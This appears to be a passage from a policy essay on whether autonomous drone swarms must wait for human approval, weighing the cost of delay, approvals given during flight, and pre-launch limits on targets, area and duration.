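The opposite objection is that a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that talk of "loops" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. In its view, people exercise accountable judgement when they authorise force before deployment, and unreliable communications make autonomous weapons increasingly critical.

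Delay can lead to deaths. Under the earlier formula for missions that lose value over time, a two-minute wait reduces the value of a search by about 2 per cent if its half-life is one hour, and by 75 per cent if its half-life is one minute. The objection is therefore weak for most reconnaissance, relay and planned missions, but strong for defence against something that will arrive within seconds.

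People can often decide while the drone is on its way. If the flight takes ten minutes and the review takes two, waiting for approval causes no delay unless the reviewer refuses. In the Munich concept, people confirm targets during this time. Planners can also prepare approvals for likely changes, such as having a particular drone take over the relay if drone A fails.

When a system must respond within seconds, people have to decide earlier and within narrower limits. The Department of Defense exempts supervised systems from its additional senior review if they defend bases, vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment, but operators must still be able to intervene. Kayser and Pletsch, who want strict rules on autonomous weapons, say that older air-defence systems raise far fewer concerns because they stay in one place, near their users, and respond to simple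 targets such as incoming projectiles. A mobile swarm that searches for targets over a wide area has none of these advantages.

The War on the Rocks argument is right that a person can exercise real judgement before launch. A commander cannot recall an artillery shell either, but the shell soon lands at a place that somebody chose. A swarm that can replan for an hour leaves much more undecided, so the longer it may act alone, the more tightly an approval given before launch has to restrict its targets, area and duration.

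A commander who requires a person to approve every new target will miss some opportunities, especially when communications are jammed. Approvals that last longer would recover some of them, but would let the drones act for longer on information that may be wrong. Before take-off, she should decide how much of each risk to accept, using a realistic estimate of how often the communications link will fail.
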